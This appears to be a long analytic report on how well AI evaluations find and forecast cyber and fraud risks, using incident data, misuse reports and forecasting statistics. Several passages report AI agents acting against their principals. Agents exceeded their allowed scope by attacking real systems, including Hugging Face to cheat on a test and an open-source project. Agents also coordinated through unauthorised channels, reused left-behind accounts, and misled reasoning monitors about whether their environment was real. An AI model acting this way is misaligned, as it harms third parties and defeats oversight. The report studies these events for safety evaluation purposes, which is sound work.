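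Test plans are more likely to have missed cooperation between agents. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. OpenAI found that the models behind the Hugging Face break-in had also communicated through unauthorised channels. According to Scientific American, they used an internal software store as a message board for weeks, and after OpenAI deleted the board, they recreated it another way. An evaluator who treats each run as an agent working alone could underestimate what a group of agents can do.

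### What a small test would miss

Suppose AISI had done only ten runs. If each run independently had a 10-in-122 chance of containing an unsanctioned action, the chance of seeing none would be

(112 ÷ 122)¹⁰ ≈ 42.5%

It would take about 35 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. These figures average over all seven models, which behaved very differently, so the table repeats the calculation for narrower cases.

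| Behaviour | Observed rate | Chance that ten independent runs would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Any unsanctioned action, all models | 10 in 122 | 42.5% |
| Any unsanctioned action, Mythos 5 | 9 in 43 | 10% |
| Any unsanctioned action, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 in 35 | 75% |
| The attack on the open-source program, Mythos 5 | 1 in 43 | 79% |

Ten runs of Mythos 5 would probably have shown that it sometimes broke the rules, but not how far it would go. The rates based on a single run are very rough.

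The runs were also not independent. Some agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, and some runs shared the same mistaken instructions. Clustering of this kind makes a small test more likely to see nothing. For example, suppose that half of all test batches have a shared fault that doubles the average rate to 20 in 122, while the other half never produce the behaviour. A batch of ten would then miss it

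0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (102 ÷ 122)¹⁰ ≈ 58%

of the time, although the average rate is unchanged. Ten runs in one set-up are therefore less informative than ten runs spread over several set-ups.

Evaluators can miss such behaviour if their runs are short, even if they do many of them. The timeline of the most serious attack covers more than 34 hours, and four similar incidents in Anthropic's own tests involved runs with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. An evaluator who stopped each run after an hour might never see an agent exhaust the ordinary approaches and try something else.

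### Behaviour that nobody noticed

A test can also produce an unlisted behaviour without anyone noticing. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude models broke into real systems during cyber evaluations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what an agent did and wrote. That search missed some transcripts, and the fourth incident, which happened in January, was not discovered until August 2026.

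Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring about break-ins through the internet, but the initial scan would have missed harmful behaviour that left no signs of internet access.

A model's reasoning can also mislead AI reviewers. Anthropic tested monitors that read this reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, one of the four, because the model's reasoning convinced them that its environment was simulated. Monitors that watch actions as they happen reliably caught the same behaviour. Monitors may be especially easy to mislead about an unlisted attack, because nobody has given them an example of it.

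Anthropic acknowledges that it did not anticipate these incidents in its pre-release testing. It had never run a cyber exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the rules, though it has since added one. But it considers the behaviour a more severe form of the biased reasoning and recklessness it had already seen, rather than a new kind of failure.

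Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in the recent incidents at several organisations was a lack of monitoring. Better records would also help evaluators recognise patterns. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Evaluators can check a new test plan against such a collection much more easily than against scattered company announcements.

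### What real attackers have shown

Most of the misuse that developers have found by investigating their own services is familiar. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a large extortion operation, a fraudulent employment scheme from North Korea, and ransomware that someone with only basic coding skills had made with AI and was selling. The full report also included a romance-scam bot, which relies on persuasion, a capability OpenAI had stopped tracking four months earlier.

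A few months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun using new malware that calls on AI to change its behaviour while it runs. The next edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), found that AI was making attackers more productive at researching targets, social engineering and writing malware. Later that year, Google discovered the zero-day exploit apparently developed with AI.

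Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covered seven areas of harm. Anthropic concluded that none of the cyber operations depended on an entirely new technique. AI had made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, so that one person could handle dozens of victims at once. But the company also identified a new category of misuse, in which people used Claude to write software for conventional weapons such as rockets and armed drones.

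The table compares four of these findings. The middle column is a judgement about how closely earlier tests matched what attackers did.

| Finding | Did existing tests cover it? | When the company found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware made by a seller with basic coding skills (Anthropic) | Partly, through tests of coding and hacking and trials with novices | After it went on sale |
| Malware that changes while it runs (Google Threat Intelligence Group) | Partly, through tests of evading detection | After attackers had begun using it |
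| Zero-day exploit developed with AI (Google Threat Intelligence Group) | Yes, through tests of finding and exploiting software flaws | Possibly before a planned mass attack |
| Software for conventional weapons (Anthropic) | Hardly, since developers' frameworks concentrated on other weapons | After one group had test-fired a rocket |

Weapons software is the clearest case of a gap in testing. The threat had been foreseen, since Anthropic's usage policy already prohibited designing weapons. The company developed new evaluations of weapons development and military targeting alongside its report, after it had seen the misuse.

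Anthropic discovered some users too late to undo the help Claude had given them. The Yemen-based group that fired the rocket seems to have failed in its test, but by the time Anthropic banned its accounts, it had built simulation tools that worked without Claude. In Mali, a consultant had used Claude to build a mass-surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system runs on local models, so banning the consultant did not stop it.

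### Why misuse reports may miss new attacks

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, offer the broadest evidence that attackers mostly use known methods. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and compared the accounts' activity with ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the non-profit MITRE. All 13,873 actions they recorded fitted an existing category.

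The perfect fit with the catalogue is less informative than it looks, because the researchers selected accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail to match to it. That selection may have left out the strangest cases. The researchers also recorded techniques individually, so an attack that combined old techniques in a new way would still fit the catalogue.

Guru and colleagues found one such combination. A group that Anthropic reported in November 2025 used Claude to carry out many stages of a spying campaign, with the model choosing what to do next. The group received the maximum risk score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk attackers each used about as many techniques as its 30. When Guru and colleagues published their analysis in June 2026, ATT&CK still had no category for an AI system that runs an attack itself.

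Evaluators were ahead of the catalogue in this case, because cyber ranges already tested whether an agent could link many steps together. The threat reports added evidence of how quickly the method spread. By September 2026, ten months after describing the spying campaign, Anthropic had found the same method in use by every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Anyone who started building a test only after the first real case would have had less than a year before the method became common.

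Investigators also tend to find what their detection systems are built to flag. Anthropic first learned of a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic from an outside group that investigates the Wagner mercenary organisation, and built automated detection for that kind of behaviour afterwards. Other users split their work into small requests that each looked harmless. A new attack type could stay hidden in the same way, particularly if no rule yet prohibits it.

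Misuse reports also provide little evidence about the newest models. Only one case in Anthropic's September report involved its most capable classes of model, Fable and Mythos, and in that case someone was trying to copy a model's abilities, not attack a victim. The lack of new techniques in these cases therefore doesn't show that stronger models wouldn't make new techniques possible.

### Searching on purpose

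Researchers can also look for surprises before attackers have access to a model. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one AI model act as a scientist and invent open-ended tasks for another model, or for itself. The system also scored the answers, and people surveyed largely agreed with its scores. It found thousands of capabilities, as well as surprising failures, in models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families.

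That is far more than a small team could list by hand, but to get from a capability to an attack type, someone still has to work out who could use the capability, against whom, and why the attack would succeed. The ability to imitate a person's writing style, for instance, could produce a harmless parody or a fraudulent email that seems to come from a company's finance director. Lu and colleagues present their results as discoveries about models' abilities and failures, not as new kinds of attack.

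Sorting through the results could take much longer than producing them. Suppose a search finds 5,000 capabilities, of which five would make a new attack possible. An AI judge recognises 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag

0.9 × 5 + 0.05 × 4,995 ≈ 254

capabilities, of which only four or five matter. At an hour each, an expert would need more than six weeks to check them. The 90% is also optimistic, because a judge has to recognise a danger that nobody has described to it.

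Järviniemi and colleagues searched more narrowly, starting from AISI's incident. They used an automated system to write 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target, and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also analysed the models' reasoning to see why the models sometimes held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
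|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Against the rules or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Against the rules or harmful |

The search found many new instances of a known attack, which showed that the incident was not limited to one model or one faulty task. It also showed that evaluators can work quickly once they know what to look for, since AISI (2026) announced the findings on 23 October, less than three months after the alert.

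The low scores may not hold under other conditions. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code, but mostly because it expected practical difficulties, so it might try if the attack were easier. Anthropic's newer models gave better reasons for refusing, but they suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their behaviour was being tested, and they might act differently if they did not suspect this. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its score of 32% is hard to apply to a real setting.

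This makes it harder to deliberately repeat AISI's accidental discovery. The agents had access to the real internet when they behaved this way, and AISI now has good reason to restrict that access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. Simulations protect bystanders, but as models get better at recognising them, their behaviour in simulations reveals less about what they would do elsewhere.

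### Estimating what a search has missed

Evaluators could learn something about the gaps in their lists by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two teams search for attack types separately, using the same definition of a type, and then compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 40 types, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team has found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it was equally likely to find any type, its 30 are also about 60% of the total, which gives

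40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50 types

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46, so about four are still missing.

The estimate assumes that the teams search independently, and this is its weak point. People who have read the same research tend to think of the same attacks and overlook the same ones, and two AI models trained on similar text may produce lists with the same gaps. The lists then overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimate of missing attacks too low. Bank fraud investigators and machine-learning researchers would make a better pair than two teams from the same laboratory. Even then, an attack that neither group could imagine would not affect the calculation, so a low estimate would not show that the list was complete.

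## Whether evaluations can forecast attacks

Once an attack type is on the list, evaluators can try to forecast how often an existing model will do something harmful across millions of requests, what later models will be able to do, and how much harm attackers will cause. The evidence is strongest for the first forecast, which needs only more data about a model evaluators already have, and weakest for the last, which depends on what criminals and defenders choose to do.

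### How often a present model will misbehave

A safety test might use a thousand queries, while popular models receive billions a day. The test will probably miss a harmful answer that appears once in a million queries, even though users will get that answer thousands of times a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to estimate such rare behaviour from a small test. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that usually gets a refusal may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Much of the risk comes from the few queries where it is highest, so they extrapolate from those:

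1. Collect test queries like those the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, *p*, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/*n*) = *a* × score + *b*, where 1/*n* is the share of queries that score at least that high.
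5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, such as the height of the worst flood in a century.

This example uses invented numbers and two points instead of ten. In a test of 1,000 queries, one query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the most dangerous query has a probability of 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). Going from 100 queries to 1,000 therefore shrinks the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the scores lie on a straight line, every further tenfold increase in queries shrinks it by the same proportion.

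| Number of queries | Exponent | Probability for the most dangerous query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

No query in the test worked more than once in 1,000 attempts, but the evaluator would expect the most successful of 100,000 queries to work about once in 50 attempts.

Small probabilities also add up. The chance that at least one of *n* queries gets a harmful answer is

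1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, this comes to 63%, although no single query is at all likely to work.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models that are now old, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the most dangerous of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings, including samples of only 100 queries, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

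Some forecasts were far off. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders, a factor of about 3,000. Most of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, so the absolute differences were small. But such errors could badly mislead a developer that needs to know whether something will happen once in a million queries or once in a thousand.

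In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues also measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little compute. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the most dangerous query would work more than half the time.

### What the method could do for fraud

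A developer could use this method to forecast how often its model will agree to write a fraudulent message. The developer would need a sample of realistic requests and a reliable way to recognise a fraudulent answer. The forecast would not show how many people these messages would deceive.

The main limitation is that the test queries must resemble the real ones. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt. A scammer whose request is refused can rephrase it, split it into harmless-looking parts or copy a method that worked for someone else, so real queries may be more dangerous than the test queries. The researchers suggest applying the method to real traffic after release, which would reduce this problem because the developer could keep updating the forecast as users' behaviour changed.

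AI agents are harder to forecast because each attempt can take a long time. Mythos 5's attack on the open-source project, for example, lasted more than a day. AISI would need thousands of runs to estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance for a single task, and would have to repeat them for other tasks. AISI also couldn't calculate the probability of such an attack directly from the model, because its many steps depend on how other people and systems respond.

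Jones and colleagues did forecast some behaviour that involved no attacker, using multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own files elsewhere. They varied the instructions that set the model's role, and forecast how likely the worst instructions were to produce the harmful choice. The average error was only 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points on questions where none of the tested instructions had made the harmful choice more likely than not. They warn that a model's answers to such questions might not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks, as happened with Mythos 5.

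### Whether precursors give enough warning

To forecast what later models will do, developers rely on precursor capabilities, which Barnett and Thiergart warn may appear only shortly before the danger or at the same time. More frequent testing helps if the gap is short, because in the worst case

warning time = gap between the capabilities − time between tests

but it doesn't help if there is no gap.

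Cyber capability is a good test of this objection because evaluators have measured it for years. So far, models have gained simpler abilities before more advanced ones. AISI has had to make its tests harder since 2023, moving from chat questions to capture-the-flag puzzles and then to simulated attacks with many steps. In spring 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Two years later, Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks.

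OpenAI's thresholds show how long the gap can be. A model reaches the "high" cyber level if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. The first three rows of the table come from Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), and the rest come from OpenAI's announcements.

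| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 scores 27% on a capture-the-flag test |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scores 76% |
| December 2025 | OpenAI says it is planning as though each new model could reach "high" |
| February 2026 | OpenAI releases the first model that it treats as "high" |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is "critical" |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI concludes that Astra is "critical" |

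The levels came in the expected order, but only about six months passed between OpenAI releasing its first "high" model and suspecting that another was "critical". A developer that tested twice a year might have had almost no warning.

The decisive evidence also came from testing Astra itself. OpenAI reached its August conclusion after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further tests, in which the model scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While taking that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

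For misuse by people, learning of a sudden dangerous capability this late may be acceptable, because thorough testing can still catch it before release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. A failed forecast then mainly leaves the developer and the public with less time to prepare.

Testing a model that acts on its own only once it is finished may be too late, because training and internal use can already be dangerous. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal evaluation. Afterwards, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Those precautions would have been more useful before the break-in.

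### How well cyber trends predict dates

A developer who knows the order in which capabilities will arrive may still not know when the next one will. To estimate the timing, evaluators measure the length of task that models can complete and extend the trend. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Over a year, the length would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the earlier rate and 5.9 at the later one, so a plan based on the November estimate would soon have been badly out of date.

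Other measurements point to rapid growth. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculates 4.2 months for METR's tests of software tasks. Despite the small gap between them, these doubling times imply about 4-fold and 7-fold growth in a year, respectively.

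Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded AISI's trend, but AISI's tasks were too easy to show by how much. The longest would take a human expert 12 hours, and only six would take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt, even under AISI's low limit on computing. AISI also timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. AISI warns that its trend line is not a prediction.

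*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives a better idea of the size of the jump. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits software flaws. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. On that trend, a model would have reached Mythos Preview's level in November 2026, but Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April.

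An error of seven months matters a great deal because the whole warning period may be that short. Suppose a precursor appears when models can do one-hour tasks and the danger begins at eight hours, three doublings later. Defenders have 24 months to prepare if task length doubles every 8 months, but about 14 if it doubles every 4.7 months. If a model capable of eight-hour tasks then arrives seven months ahead of the trend, they have about 7.

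Epoch AI could not say whether Mythos Preview was also far ahead at finding flaws, because no suitable benchmark existed. In May, 21 organisations disclosed serious flaws at a rate 262% above their 2025 average, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

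What attackers can do may change suddenly even when the trend is perfectly straight, as Wiblin argues about Mythos in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*. An attack that requires five steps may fail until a model can complete all five, and then start to work after a small improvement.

The Hugging Face break-in shows that benchmarks can predict whether models are capable of an attack, but not what will lead them to attack. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that earlier tests had given good reason to think models could carry out such an attack, although nobody could easily have predicted the details. The claim about ability is convincing because several independent tests had already shown it. But Epoch AI wrote after the incident, and nobody could have predicted from ability alone that models would attack another company to cheat on a test.

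Developers can also estimate when a capability will spread beyond their control. AISI found that the best open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cyber tests. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If the newer gap held, a capability that first appeared in a closed model in April would appear in an open-weight model between August and November. Epoch AI cautions that the latest closed models jumped so far ahead that past delays may not predict future ones well.

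### Whether social engineering has a comparable trend

The phishing experiments do not form a trend because they differed in too many ways besides the model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites an automated phishing tool from 2018, before ChatGPT, that got 30% to 66% of its targets to click. Placing that result in sequence with the 54% from 2024 and the German university's 10% would suggest that AI is getting worse at phishing. Comparing AI with human experts in the same experiment removes some of these differences, but the time the experts spent on each target also varied between experiments.

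To measure a trend, evaluators would have to give each new model the same task, with similar participants and the same human baseline. Developers could repeat Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments with each new model, although those test persuasion, not fraud. For long scams, evaluators could measure how long a model can keep up a deception, much as AISI measures the length of cyber tasks.

### From capability to harm

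To forecast harm, researchers have to combine what a model can do with what attackers and their targets will do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each multiplies four quantities:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

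One way to forecast an attack's chance of success is to estimate the chance of success at each step, assuming the earlier steps succeeded. Forecasters can then multiply these estimates to get the overall chance, even if success at one step makes success at the next more likely.

One of their scenarios is ransomware against small firms. About ten experienced criminals, with around $1 million, break into a company of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public web application. They steal its data, lock its files and demand a ransom, typically about $100,000. The next table shows the calculation with invented numbers, not the researchers' estimates.

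| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attacks per group each year | 40 | 60 |
| Chance of getting in | 25% | 40% |
| Chance of then running malicious code | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of then spreading through the network | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of then stealing and locking the data | 80% | 80% |
| Overall chance of success | 8% | 12.8% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 |
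| Expected yearly harm | $80 million | $230 million |

In this example, AI improves only one step of the attack, but the harm nearly triples because there are also more groups and each attacks more often. A test of how well a model exploits software flaws would mainly help estimate the chance of getting in.

Murray and colleagues put these quantities into a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities affect which others. Each quantity has a range of possible values with probabilities attached. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and calculates the harm each time, which produces a range of forecasts.

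Jackson and colleagues recommend such networks partly because researchers can update them when new evidence arrives. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that AI-run phishing has become widespread. The analyst expects a sharp rise in phishing reports with 80% probability if it has, and with 30% probability if it hasn't. After seeing a sharp rise, the analyst should revise the 30% to

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 53%

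The rise in phishing reports is fairly weak evidence of widespread AI phishing, because reports often rise for other reasons. The Anti-Phishing Working Group counted about four times as many attacks in the second quarter of 2025 as in the same quarter of 2020, but ChatGPT appeared more than two years into that period.

### Where judgement dominates

These models use expert judgment to convert benchmark scores into estimates of risk. Murray and colleagues showed nine security experts selected tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. They asked, in effect, how the number of attacks or the chance of success would change if criminals had an AI model that could solve a given task and every easier one. For the ransomware scenario, each expert had to give 50 estimates, with a range for each, then discuss them with the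 others and revise them. A new AI model's score determines which of these estimates the calculation uses.

Converting a model's results into a single difficulty level is debatable, because models do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best result available on BountyBench was five solved tasks, which the researchers ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from the easiest. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, so the researchers treated the model as able to solve those 14 and nothing harder. The model had actually failed 12 of those 14 and solved three much harder tasks.

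The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and such disagreements can easily dominate the forecast. If one expert thinks AI will let each group make 50 attacks a year and another thinks 200, their forecasts of harm will differ fourfold even if they agree on everything else. By contrast, if attacks already have an 80% chance of success, a higher chance can raise the forecast by at most a quarter.

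Human experts are slow and expensive, so Murray and colleagues used them for only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five security experts. To check this approach, they also ran it on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In the final calculation, the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts' did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

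Of the nine scenarios, a simple phishing attack on a business showed the largest increase in risk from the AI available at the time. This is plausible, since AI can research targets and write to them cheaply, but the estimate rests on some of the weakest evidence. The researchers had no benchmark for social engineering, so simulated experts based the estimate on hacking and coding tasks.

Murray and colleagues tell readers not to treat their results as a forecast. Their risk models leave out new defences, assume that criminals can get around an AI model's safeguards, and cannot represent entirely new types of attack. The risk models still help researchers find out why people disagree. If two experts differ only about how many attacks a group can carry out in a year, researchers know to measure that next.

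### Forecasts that met events

Forecasts about AI-enabled social engineering are hard to check afterwards. Jackson and colleagues discuss one from 2022, when Lohn and Jackson modelled how AI might affect cyberattacks. In their model, AI matched human phishing experts, at a click rate of 30%, only in scenarios with optimistic assumptions about its abilities. AI later matched the experts in the experiment with 101 volunteers but not in the German one, so whether the forecast was too cautious depends on which experiment is used to judge it.

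In August 2023, the security firm Mandiant expected generative AI to greatly increase the threat from social engineering in the coming years, although it had so far seen attackers make only limited use of it. Jackson and colleagues consider this forecast correct because by January 2025 Google had found hacking groups using Gemini for many tasks, including phishing. Google's finding shows that more attackers had adopted AI, but not that they deceived more people or stole more money. Mandiant had also given no figure or date that could have proved its forecast wrong.

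OpenAI's warning of December 2025 came closer to a proper forecast, because it named a defined level and a model reached that level about two months later. OpenAI had also warned about biological risks in June 2025, a month before it released a model it rated "high" in that category. But OpenAI gave no probabilities, and a company that prepares for every new model to be dangerous will eventually be right. To judge its forecasting skill, outsiders would also need to know how often it wrongly expected a model to reach a level.

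### What a forecasting evaluation would need

A forecasting evaluation would begin with a test that researchers repeat on every major model. They would need to keep some tasks unchanged so that scores remain comparable, and add harder ones before the best models reach the maximum score. They should also keep the human standard fixed. If an expert gets seven minutes per target one year and an hour the next, researchers can't tell whether the AI has changed.

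Evaluators would also need to record how much money and human time each attempt takes, and to learn from banks how many attempts end in theft. Without those figures, they could not forecast whether an attack would become more common if it took less money or time.

Predictions need a date, a probability and a clear way to settle them, all of which "AI will make scams worse" lacks. A better prediction would be, "There is a 70% chance that Americans will report losing more than a stated amount to callers posing as relatives in 2027." Researchers could settle this without proving that a caller used AI, which victims often cannot know. They could separately forecast AI's share of the calls and check it on a sample of recordings.

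The Brier score, a standard way to score such predictions, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and someone who gives it 20% scores 0.64. To show that AI evaluations add anything to a forecast, forecasts based on them should also be more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming that losses will grow as fast as they did last year.

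Catastrophic attacks are too rare to show whether forecasts of them are accurate. If a forecaster gives a 2% chance of a disaster each year and none happens for five years, the result hardly distinguishes that forecast from one of 0.2% or 5%. Forecasters can build a record faster on more frequent events, such as a model reaching a defined capability level, an open-weight model catching up with closed ones, or a known scam spreading to a new country. A poor record on these events would be a good reason to doubt a forecaster's predictions of disasters, though a good record would not prove those predictions reliable.

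A forecast can turn out wrong because people act on it. If a forecast of more calls from scammers posing as relatives leads banks to delay suspicious payments, losses may fall and the forecaster will seem to have exaggerated. Forecasters can reduce this problem by making two predictions, one assuming that defences stay the same and one assuming that banks introduce the delay. They can score only the prediction whose condition comes true, but they can also predict things that banks don't control, such as the cost of making a convincing call.
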